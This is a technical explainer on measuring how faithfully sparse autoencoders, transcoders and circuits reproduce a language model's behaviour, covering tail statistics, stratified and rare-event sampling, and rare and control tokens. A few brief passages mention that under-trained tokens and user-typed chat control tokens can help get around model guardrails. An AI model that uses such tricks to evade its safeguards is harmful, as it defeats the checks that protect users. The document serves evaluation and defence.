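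A replacement for part of a chat model should be tested on text in the chat format. A chat model normally receives markers that show where each turn begins and ends. Raw web text has none, so a test on it never checks the replacement at those positions. Kissane and colleagues wrapped each Pile document in the markers of a user's message. This tests the replacement on the markers, but an encyclopedia article inside a user's turn is still little like a real chat. When testing on real chats, the tester should also score the assistant's tokens separately from the user's. A deployed chat model never has to predict what the user will type, so agreement on the user's tokens has little practical value.

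**Match the corpus to the claim.** Kissane and colleagues trained one SAE on the Pile and one on a large public log of chats, with 400 million tokens for each, and tested both on both:

| Training text | Test text | Added loss (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 0.280 | 1.32 | 97.11% |
| Pile | Chat logs | 0.502 | 1.65 | 95.07% |
| Chat logs | Chat logs | 0.390 | 1.48 | 96.18% |
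| Chat logs | Pile | 0.616 | 1.85 | 93.66% |

The SAE trained on the Pile added 1.8 times as much loss on chats as on the Pile, while its score fell by only two points. Each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on, though the exact ratios are uncertain because there was only one SAE per corpus. A good result therefore supports a claim about average behaviour on the kind of text tested.

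Even for a chat product, public chat logs aren't an ideal test set, because many different models wrote the answers in them. A deployed model's input includes its own earlier output, so the closest match is real requests followed by the original model's answers. The tester can generate these answers once and score every candidate replacement on them. Always picking the most likely token makes the answers reproducible, but Felicio found that base models then fall into loops, so those models needed natural text instead. If a product samples its answers at random, it is better to sample the test answers the same way.

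Whether to average over tokens or prompts depends on the claim being tested. Averaging over tokens gives long documents more weight, while averaging within each prompt first gives every prompt the same weight. If a test set has 99 chats of 100 tokens with a mean KL of 0.01, plus one 10,000-token document with a mean KL of 0.10, the average per token is 0.055 and the average per prompt is 0.011. The per-token average suits a claim about how often the model picks a different token, and the per-prompt average suits a claim about the typical request. Cutting text into blocks of equal length makes the two averages identical, but it does so by dropping short documents or joining unrelated ones.

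### How large current checks are

Sample sizes in published checks vary enormously, and so does what the researchers measure on each input:

| Check | Inputs | Positions scored | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee (2024) | 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens | about 2 million | KL divergence and loss |
| Kissane and colleagues (2024) | 20 examples of 2,048 tokens | about 41,000 | loss recovered, added loss |
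| Mao and colleagues (2026) | 50 prompts for each of three tasks, per model | one per prompt | top token, KL divergence |
| Felicio (2026) | 512 prompts in one of five test sets | every token of the original's answers | KL divergence, total variation, flips |

Mao and colleagues report high agreement and an average KL divergence below 0.003. They computed the divergence over the 100 highest-scoring tokens at the single position where their analysis starts. That suits their analysis, but it can't support a claim that the same transcoders preserve the model's behaviour in general conversation.

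Counting positions can also exaggerate how much evidence a check provides. Kissane and colleagues scored about 270 times as many positions per model as Mao and colleagues did, but drew them from only 20 examples. Tokens in one document share a subject, a language and a style, so a replacement that handles one badly will often handle its neighbours badly too. For a claim about how performance varies across documents, the sample size is closer to the 20 examples than to the 41,000 positions.

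## How many inputs, and why the average is not enough

The rarer a large divergence is, the less it affects the mean. If one prompt in 10,000 diverges by 5 nats and the rest match, the mean rises by only 0.0005 nats, which is 1% of a 0.05-nat tolerance. Yet if the original model gave its next token a probability near 1 on that prompt, the spliced model gives the same token a probability of about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of containing no such prompt (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90), so the tester may never see one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, users would encounter a one-in-10,000 divergence more than 250,000 times a day.

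A tester who cares about these prompts has to count them or measure the tail of the divergences directly. Both usually take far more inputs than estimating an average.

### The rule of three

Call an input a failure if its divergence exceeds the tolerance ε, and let f be the true share of failures in the test distribution. A randomly drawn input passes with probability 1 − f, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

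(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

f ≈ 3/n

The last step uses ln(1 − f) ≈ −f, which is accurate when f is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three.

| Inputs tested, no failures | 95% upper bound on the share of failures |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |

If none of n inputs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. If the tester sees failures, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n after one, 6.3/n after two and 9.2/n after four. Mao and colleagues used 150 prompts per model and saw two to four changed top tokens, so the true rate of such changes could be as high as about 4% to 6%.

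The n in these formulas is the number of independent draws, so for the test by Kissane and colleagues it is 20, the number of documents. Even if all 20 had passed, up to 14% of similar documents could still fail. Three hundred prompts made from one template by changing a name are not 300 independent draws if the claim is about prompts in general.

After a tester finds a failure and retrains the replacement, the rule applies only to a run on fresh prompts, so each repair also increases the number of inputs needed.

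The bound applies only to the distribution the inputs came from. For example, 300,000 English chats without a failure do not bound the failure rate on Python code.

### Three circuits and a million pairs

Researchers who test a circuit mostly report how well it agrees with the full model on average. By contrast, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured how badly three published circuits do on their worst inputs. Each circuit is supposed to explain how a small language model completes one kind of text:

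- Indirect object identification (IOI), in GPT-2 small. After "Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model should continue with "Tiffany".
- Greater-than, also in GPT-2 small. After "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", it should continue with a two-digit number above 94.
- Docstring, in a four-layer model with attention blocks only. The model reads a Python function and the start of its documentation, and should name the next parameter.

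They ran the circuits with resample ablation, which replaces the signals outside the circuit with signals from a different input:

1. Pick a clean input x and a corrupted input x̃ built from a similar template, with other names, objects or years.
2. Run the full model on both, and record what each component adds to the residual stream.
3. Run the model on x again. Wherever the circuit omits the connection from a component X to a later component Y, subtract X's clean contribution from Y's input and add its corrupted one.
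4. Compute the KL divergence from the full model's output on x to the output of this altered run.

The swap in step 3 is simple because the residual stream is a sum. It also lets one component pass its clean output to some later components and its corrupted output to others.

For each task, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted inputs and ran all one million pairs. In a further run, they matched the pairs as the circuits' original tests had, for example by keeping the place and the object the same in both IOI sentences. The divergences, in nats, were:

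| | IOI, mixed | Docstring, mixed | Greater-than, mixed | IOI, matched | Docstring, matched | Greater-than, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| 95th percentile | 7.99 | 6.66 | 3.77 | 1.65 | 3.29 | 0.20 |
| 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| 99.9th percentile | 10.81 | 9.46 | 4.63 | 3.85 | 6.06 | 0.46 |
| 99.99th percentile | 12.25 | 10.58 | 4.91 | 5.34 | 7.33 | 0.54 |
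| Maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

With mixed pairs, even the mean divergences are large enough to show a problem without a tail quantile. Where the full model is nearly certain of a name, a divergence of 5.15 leaves that name with a probability of about 0.6%. The average is more misleading in the matched IOI column, where the mean is 0.59 and the worst pair's divergence is 15 times as large.

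Whether the mixed inputs were a fair test depends on the claim. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the circuit should still work when the object and place change, because the published explanation of the IOI circuit is entirely about names: some attention heads detect a repeated name and others suppress it. This is a good argument against the claim that the circuit explains the behaviour completely. But the original researchers had tested a narrower claim, in which the omitted parts still carried the right object and place. The mixed results don't refute that claim, though the matched results do count against it, at least in the tail. In one matched pair, the full model correctly predicts "Stephen", while the circuit confidently repeats "Jacob", the giver.

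The worst IOI inputs look ordinary. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many involve romantic objects, and they suggest that some parts outside the circuit stay inactive until such an object appears. Six of the ten worst mixed pairs have a kiss or a necklace, though the worst one has a basketball. Four of the ten use the same sentence about Erica, Justin and a kiss, so the list is weaker evidence than ten separate examples would be. In all ten, the right answer is a woman's name and the corrupted sentence contains only names more common among men, so this pattern fits the list better than romantic objects do.

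The matched pairs help to separate the two explanations, because the pattern in the names disappears there, but eight of the ten worst still involve a kiss, necklace or ring. Grouping all the mixed pairs by object also showed especially high divergences for "kiss" and "necklace", along with some bad combinations of other objects and places. The romantic pattern is therefore probably real, but nobody has found its cause. The data contain only eight objects, so the failure rate on any other object is unknown.

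The docstring circuit has a different weakness. Seven of its ten worst mixed pairs share one corrupted input, a function with a parameter called "file", and the circuit tends to predict "file" although the clean function has no such parameter.

The greater-than circuit is more robust, and its top token matches the full model's even in its ten worst mixed pairs. As one would expect, these pairs have a late year such as 1694 in the clean input and an early one such as 1601 in the corrupted input. Only five two-digit numbers are greater than 94, while 98 of them are greater than 01. If the model spread its probability evenly over the allowed numbers, completely confusing the two cases would produce a divergence of ln(98/5) ≈ 3.0. That accounts for much, but not all, of the 5.31. With matched pairs, no divergence exceeds 0.60.

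### Tail quantiles and their sample sizes

The rule of three requires a tolerance that defines what counts as a failure. A tail quantile, the divergence that only a small stated share of inputs exceeds, can be reported without one, and readers can compare it with their own tolerance.

The quantile of a sample can easily fall below the true one, which would make the replacement look better than it is. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso avoid this by reading off a slightly higher quantile. To bound the true quantile at level p, they add a safety margin s, sort the n divergences from low to high, and take the one at position k = ⌈(p + s)·n⌉. This value falls below the true quantile only if at least k of the n divergences do, and each does so with probability p (when the divergences have no ties). So

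Pr(the k-th smallest value is at least the true quantile) = F(k − 1; n, p),

where F(k − 1; n, p) is the binomial probability of at most k − 1 successes in n trials. The formula makes no assumption about the shape of the tail. Two rows of their sample-size table show the range:

| True percentile to bound | Sample percentile used as the bound | Confidence | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
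| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

With 59 inputs, position k is the last one, so the bound is the largest divergence. This is the rule of three again, since 3/59 is about 5%. The same reasoning gives 299 inputs for the 99th percentile, 2,995 for the 99.9th and 29,956 for the 99.99th, all at 95% confidence. These are the smallest samples that give a valid bound, but the bound can be very loose, because the largest of 2,995 values may lie far above the 99.9th percentile. In the second row of the table, the bound is the 16th largest of 31,236 values, which is usually much closer to the true percentile.

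A reported maximum should always include the number of inputs tested. Adding inputs can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a replacement with a maximum of 3 nats over 1,000 prompts may well be worse than one with a maximum of 4 nats over 100,000.

The million mixed pairs aren't independent, because every clean input appears in 1,000 of them. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso therefore suggest counting them as 1,000 independent samples, which they consider an underestimate. With 1,000 independent samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with about 93% confidence. A sample of that size can't reliably bound the 99.99th percentile, because even the largest of 1,000 independent values has less than a 10% chance of exceeding it. They drew the million matched pairs independently, so about 100 of those should lie above the true 99.99th percentile, which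 makes the matched figures much more reliable.

### Sampling by stratum

A random sample contains few of the inputs that are rare in the population, and those may be the ones on which the replacement fails. In stratified sampling, the tester divides the population into subgroups, draws a chosen number of inputs from each, and then weights the results by how common each stratum really is. Suppose a product's traffic has three strata and the tester can afford 10,000 inputs:

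| Stratum | Share of traffic | Inputs tested | Flips | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English chats | 95% | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Source code | 4.9% | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Welsh chats | 0.1% | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% |

Dividing all 192 flips by 10,000 gives 1.92%, but that is the flip rate of a population in which a fifth of users write Welsh. If stratum h makes up a share W_h of the traffic and has a measured flip rate f_h from n_h inputs, the estimate for the traffic is

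f = Σ W_h · f_h = 0.95 × 0.002 + 0.049 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.08 ≈ 0.25%.

The variance of the stratified estimate is Σ W_h² · f_h(1 − f_h)/n_h, which gives a standard error of 0.056 percentage points. A plain random sample of the same size would have estimated the overall rate slightly more precisely, with a standard error of 0.050 points, but it would have contained about ten Welsh chats, too few to establish that one in twelve of them flips. The stratified sample gives the tester a usable figure for each stratum.

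Tail quantiles need the same weights. Each input from stratum h represents W_h/n_h of the population, so the tester sorts all the inputs by divergence and adds up their weights, starting with the largest divergence, until the total reaches the stated share.

The rule of three applies within each stratum, with a small correction when all the bounds must hold at once. With three strata, the chance of error in each must fall from 5% to a third of that, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.1/n.

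The shares W_h usually come from usage logs. If they are wrong, the combined estimate is wrong too, but the flip rate within each stratum remains valid. That is a good reason to report the strata separately even when the claim is about the whole population.

It is best to choose strata before looking at any results. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso in effect made strata afterwards, when they grouped their pairs by object and place. That is a sensible way to find a weakness, but a group picked because it did badly will tend to look worse than it is, so its failure rate should be measured again on new inputs.

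### Failures too rare to sample

By the rule of three, a tester needs 300 million inputs without a failure to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 100 million, and few testers can run that many. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate such probabilities with far fewer runs. In language models with one, two and four layers, they estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction on random inputs. They chose tokens for which this probability was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They ran 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true values, but limited each estimation method to 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls.

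Their more successful approach was importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the test distribution p, one draws them from another distribution q in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference:

Pr(failure under p) = average over x from q of [ p(x)/q(x) if x fails, and 0 otherwise ].

Suppose failures make up one in a million inputs under p but one in ten under q, and p(x)/q(x) is 0.00001 for each failing input. Among 1,000 inputs drawn from q, about 100 fail, so the estimated failure rate under p is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. Stratified sampling uses the same correction, but with one weight per group instead of one per input.

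Finding a good q is the hard part. Wu and Hilton tried two methods, both of which use gradients to see which input tokens push the model towards the target. One adjusts the probability of each input token separately and did better on the smaller models. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can pick up combinations of tokens, and did better on the larger models.

They also tried quadratic logit decomposition, a method that doesn't require finding a failing input. It records the model's final activations on n ordinary inputs, splits each activation into two parts, and recombines the parts in all n² ways. With 65,536 inputs, this produces over four billion artificial activations, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion. However, the method assumes that the two parts are independent, which they may not be. In their tests, it performed better than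 plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

That ranking depends on a correction that a real tester couldn't make, because it uses the true probabilities. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, so Wu and Hilton used those probabilities to fit an adjustment for each method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the raw estimates on the same benchmark. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that triggered them. This error is especially serious for a claim of equivalence, since a tester could easily mistake a failed search for evidence that no failures exist.

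Parulekar and Liu propose splitting the rare event into steps. A probability of one in a million is the product of six probabilities of one in ten, each of which is easy to estimate. Their method starts from a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter threshold. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the older methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer one. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, quadratic logit decomposition did best because its errors are mostly overestimates, a bias an auditor might reasonably prefer.

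None of this gives a guarantee. The new method samples from a fitted distribution of activations, some of which real text may never produce, and Parulekar and Liu say that its estimates are not certified bounds. Both papers also use inputs whose tokens are drawn independently, unlike those in natural prompts. Wu and Hilton define the problem for any yes-or-no property of a model's output, so "the two models differ by more than ε" would qualify if the tester treated the pair as a single model, but their experiments concern one model at a time. To apply importance sampling to a splice, a tester would need an input distribution that assigns every prompt a known probability, such as that of a language model that writes the prompts.

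Other work adds methods but does not yet cover spliced models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method that uses no samples, for networks with random weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a framework for whole texts and describes the field as in its infancy.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

A model that samples its answers can also fail rarely on one fixed prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested several chat models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most likely token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. A spliced model could therefore make harmful answers a hundred times more likely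 without changing any answer in a test that collects one response per prompt.

Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities by sampling from a version of the model that they have altered to be less safe, then reweighting the answers with the importance-sampling formula. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. A tester could use this method on the original and the spliced model and compare the two probabilities. But ordinary rewordings of a request changed the probability by orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording does not reliably predict the probability for another.

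Liu and colleagues do not need an altered model. They generate many answers in parallel, pause at intervals, and group the unfinished answers by how likely each seems to end in a failure. Groups that seem more likely to fail get more copies, others get fewer, and each copy carries a weight so that every group keeps its total probability. The final estimate is the sum of the weights of the failed answers. They prove that this estimate is right on average however the groups are formed, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

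### Extrapolating the tail

One can measure how close each tested input came to failing and extrapolate to a larger set, instead of hunting for failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a sampled answer shows the behaviour, and then estimated how high it would be for the worst query in a much larger set. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. They assumed that −ln Q(n) follows a power law in n for large n, and fitted that power law using the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set.

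For example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.001 and the worst in 1,000 has 0.01. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6, when n increases tenfold. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 3.1 and then 2.0, giving probabilities of about 0.05 for the worst query in 10,000 and 0.13 for the worst in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test set. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Over a wider range of set sizes, 72% were that close, and 34% of the forecasts were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, so some of the errors must have been very large.

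The same idea could work for a replacement component, using the divergence on each prompt instead of the elicitation probability, but someone would first have to check that the divergence has an equally regular tail. The method also requires the worst failures to be extreme cases of something already visible in the sample. If a transcoder breaks completely on one token that occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts, a test set of 1,000 prompts will probably not contain that token, and the ten highest divergences will then show no sign of the failure.

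Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but they point out that adversaries may break this assumption by adapting their queries to the model. A user who finds one prompt on which the spliced model misbehaves can send it a million times, however rare it was in the test distribution. Testers therefore also search for such prompts directly.

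## Testing on rare tokens and unusual activations

Testers can predict some of the inputs on which a replacement will fail before they do any sampling or searching. These inputs contain tokens that were rare in the replacement's training data, or positions where the original model's activations are unusually large.

### Why rare things get little capacity

Training minimizes an average, so an error counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a learned direction reduces the squared error by g on a fraction p of tokens, it lowers the average squared error by p · g. A direction for a concept that appears once in a million tokens must therefore reduce the error 1,000 times as much per appearance as a direction for one that appears once in a thousand. Otherwise, the SAE can lower the average error more by using the direction for the more common concept. Rare concepts also take longer to learn.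 *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that for an isolated feature, the average gradient is proportional to how often the feature is active.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) found features for only about 60% of London boroughs in its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, although the model could list all of them. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, an SAE had an even chance of having a feature for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of active features. The largest SAE had about 12 million active features. The paper estimates that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion features. A missing feature suggests a concept to test, but it doesn't prove that the information is missing, because several broader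 features can specify a concept together.

*Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025) found that a public SAE for GPT-2 small reconstructed single tokens better the more common they were in web text. The trend was weaker for pairs of tokens, possibly because common tokens make up most pairs. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), tokens outside the 10,000 most frequent make up 80% of GPT-2 small's vocabulary but account for only 27.8% of the single-token features in its first layer. Widening the dictionary doesn't always help. In the GPT-2 SAEs of *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), common features fired almost as reliably as possible at every width, but rare features fired less reliably in the widest dictionary than in narrower ones.

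Training can also give rare failures more weight. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) replaced the average loss with a tilted loss, (1/t) · ln(average of e^(t·L)), where L is the loss on one example. If 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 10, the ordinary average is 1.09, but the tilted loss at t = 1 is 5.4 because the rare failure dominates. They report better coverage of rare concepts at similar perplexity, but less precise control over individual concepts. Knowing how a replacement was trained can therefore help in deciding which strata need the most inputs.

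Quantization can also damage a model's handling of rare words, even though it involves no dictionary. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) asked 27 compressed models to define 429 rare English words and use them in sentences. At about 2.6 bits per weight, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters gave 20–67% fewer correct definitions than its baseline, while most models above 3 billion held up well. One small model responded that "dirge" was not a recognized word but still used it in fluent sentences. A rare-word stratum should therefore include questions whose answers depend on the word's meaning. Perplexity was a poor guide to the damage, rising by 44.7% in one model that lost 3.6% of its correct definitions and by 47.6% in another that lost 43.6%.

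Rarity doesn't always predict damage. Singh and colleagues cite a study of models with 8 to 9 billion parameters in which compression hurt performance on questions about popular entities more than on questions about obscure ones. In *As easy as PIE*, Tropeano and Ruotsalo (2025) found that pruning did most of its harm on a particular subset of texts, regardless of how common their class was. These texts tended to be longer and more complex. Dividing inputs by frequency is a good first step, but similar results across frequencies don't rule out damage on other subsets of inputs.

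### Under-trained vocabulary tokens

Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often on different data. The vocabulary can then contain tokens that the model almost never saw. The best-known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", which made some models produce nonsense. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find such tokens from a model's weights:

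1. Set aside tokens that no text can produce, and those that hold only part of a character.
2. Rank the rest by an indicator of how little training they received. Many models keep separate vectors for reading and writing a token. In these, the indicator is the length of the reading vector, because training often shrinks unused vectors towards zero. Where a model shares one vector for both, the indicator is its similarity in direction to the vectors of known unused tokens.
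3. Take the most suspicious 2% and prompt the model to repeat each one.
4. Confirm a token as under-trained if the model never gives it a probability of 1% or more.

To check the shortcut in step 3, they ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens of OLMo, a model with public training data. That turned up 191 under-trained tokens, against 175 when they tested only the top 2%. Counts vary widely between models:

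| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

The two Gemma models have vocabularies of the same size, but the detection flags very different numbers of tokens in each, so a tester should run it on the original model rather than reuse a list from a related model.

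To build the stratum, the tester writes each confirmed token into several templates, such as a request to copy it, a question about it and a line of code that contains it. The tester then tokenizes each finished prompt to check that the token is still there, because a leading space or a neighbouring symbol can make the tokenizer split the string differently. Running the same templates with common tokens provides a control, since an odd template could also cause a high divergence. The tester scores both the token's position and the positions after it, since later positions attend to the token.

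The original model often behaves erratically on under-trained tokens, and a strict claim of equivalence requires the spliced model to reproduce that behaviour, though few users would want it to. Almost nobody types such strings, so this stratum deserves almost no weight when the claim is about average behaviour in ordinary traffic. It matters more when someone is looking for failures, because that person chooses the inputs. Land and Bartolo warn that under-trained tokens may help people get around a model's guardrails, and that a model that retrieves outside documents can process them by accident.

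### Control tokens

The objection fails for the control tokens that mark turns in the chat format, because they occur in every chat. If a replacement was trained on plain web text, its training data may not have included these tokens at all. There seems to be no published measurement of divergence at these tokens alone.

An average over all positions can hide large divergences on rare tokens. Suppose a chat has 600 tokens, of which 6 are control tokens. If the mean divergence is 1 nat at the control tokens and 0.01 nats elsewhere, the overall mean is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 nats, well within a tolerance of 0.05.

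Two predictions should be reported separately. The first is the prediction at the last token of the template, which determines the answer's first word. This is also why some refusal tests measure the model there. The second is the probability of the end marker wherever an answer might end, which determines whether the model stops or continues. At most other control tokens, the prediction is unused because the program or the user supplies what comes next, but the activations still affect later positions. One can measure this effect by using the replacement only at the control tokens, keeping the original component everywhere else, and computing the divergence over the answer.

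The list of control tokens should come from the tokenizer's configuration and the chat template. The detection method above is unreliable for these tokens, because a marker may appear constantly in a model's input without the model ever having to generate it. Land and Bartolo found a start marker that had clearly appeared in one model's training, yet the model produced it with a probability of only about one in 100 million. They also found tokenizers that accept control tokens typed as plain text, so a user may be able to place a marker where the template never puts one. If the product's tokenizer allows this, the stratum should include some misplaced markers.

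### First tokens and massive activations

In many Transformers, a few positions, very often including the first, have activations far larger than all the others. These massive activations are concentrated in a few dimensions and can be nearly the same regardless of the text. Early MLP blocks add them to the residual stream, and later attention blocks direct much of their attention to those positions, which are called attention sinks.

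Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, from GPT-2 to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. In these layers, about 70% to 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). If w is PC1's share of the variance, then

total unexplained = w · (unexplained along PC1) + (1 − w) · (unexplained elsewhere).

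The SAEs reproduced PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and the unexplained fraction of the variance outside PC1 is roughly the total unexplained fraction divided by 1 − w. For Qwen 2.5 7B, that is 0.00037 / 0.00112 ≈ 0.33, so the SAE failed to explain about a third of the variance outside PC1 even though it explained 99.96% of the total variance.

| Model | Variance along PC1 | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1 |
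|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

By the usual score, the Qwen SAE is the best of these four. Outside PC1, it is the worst.

The length of the test passages also changes the score. A public sparse autoencoder (SAE) for Pythia-160M left 2.4% of the variance unexplained on 128-token passages and 11.9% on 2,049-token passages. Outside the first principal component, its error was slightly lower on the longer passages, at 17.8% compared with 19.4%. First tokens make up a larger share of short passages, and they add variance that the SAE explains easily.

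This distortion affects component error but not added loss. By added loss, the Qwen SAE looks ordinary, at 0.115 nats compared with 0.081 for GPT-2. This is another reason to base claims about behaviour on the model's output.

Many evaluations skip the first token. In GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, this reduces the first principal component's share of the variance from 97% to 3–4%, and the usual score becomes informative again. In Gemma 2 2B, the special tokens must be dropped too. In Qwen 2.5 7B, neither exclusion helps, and the first principal component still accounts for 99.7% of the variance.

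Leaving large activations out of training has a much worse side effect. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without them, and on ordinary tokens it did very slightly better than the standard one. When they spliced it in at every position, the loss was 5.32 nats instead of 4.11, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.3. For Gemma 2 2B, the loss rose from 3.04 to 3.77. Someone who scored these SAEs only on ordinary tokens would see none of this damage.

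Several public collections of SAEs also exclude some tokens or activations. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope leave out start, end and padding tokens, and Qwen Scope removed extremely large activations before training. On all tokens, one Qwen Scope SAE did slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. With the largest 0.8% of activations excluded, it left 24% of the variance unexplained.

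A claim should therefore state the positions at which the replacement runs. Researchers can legitimately use an SAE everywhere except the first token and keep the original activation there, but the result then doesn't show how the SAE performs at that token. Delisle and Tan use a less drastic method, removing PC1 before the SAE and adding it back afterwards. This reduced the added loss by 44% in Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 3% in Llama 3.1 8B. The claim should mention this step too, because part of the original activation bypasses the SAE.

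A tester can build the stratum by running the original model on ordinary text, recording the length of the activation vector at every position, and flagging positions where it is more than ten times the median. The cutoff hardly matters where there is a wide gap between ordinary and large activations. In the early and middle layers of the Qwen Scope test, cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median all removed about 0.8% of activations. The tester can then splice in the replacement only at the flagged positions, do a separate run with it only at the others, and compare the divergence at all later positions. It is hard to predict which run will do worse, since the squared error outside PC1 was 18 times as high on Qwen's large activations as on its ordinary ones, but less than half as high on GPT-2's.

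### Rare languages, scripts and encodings

A tokenizer that lacks a token for a character encodes it as several byte tokens. A replacement fitted mostly to English may have seen few of these byte sequences. Land and Bartolo also found under-trained tokens for archaic Chinese characters, for Korean syllables that never occur in normal text, and for a letter of the Limbu script.

Some under-trained tokens can occur in ordinary input. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return appear untrained, and in the Mistral models most under-trained tokens are runs of punctuation that end in a carriage return. Windows text files have a carriage return at the end of every line, so a user can send these tokens by pasting in some code.

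Matched pairs work best for this stratum. One set can contain the same sentences in several languages, which keeps the subject fixed. Another can contain the same files with different line endings, with and without emoji, and with text garbled by the wrong encoding. Testers should report divergence per sentence as well as per token, because a rare script needs more tokens for the same sentence and some of the extra tokens may be easy to predict. People who read the language should also check some answers. Singh and colleagues cite a study of compressed models in which automatic benchmarks showed a 1.7% drop in Japanese, while human raters scoring realistic prompts reported a 16.0% drop. Switching languages also changes the topics and style of the text, and this wider shift needs its own test.

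### Reporting by frequency

The simplest way to expose weaknesses on rare tokens is to group positions by how common their input token is and report each group separately. The counts should come from the replacement's training data, since a chat marker can be common for the original model and absent from the text used to train the SAE. With invented figures and a tolerance of 0.05 nats for the mean divergence, a report might look like this:

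| Frequency of the input token | Share of positions | Mean KL (nats) | Contribution to overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | 80% | 0.020 | 0.0160 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1 million | 18.9% | 0.045 | 0.0085 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100 million | 1.09% | 0.30 | 0.0033 |
| Below 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 2.5 | 0.0003 |
| All positions | 100% | 0.028 | 0.028 |

The overall mean passes easily, though the third group exceeds the tolerance sixfold and the rarest group fiftyfold.

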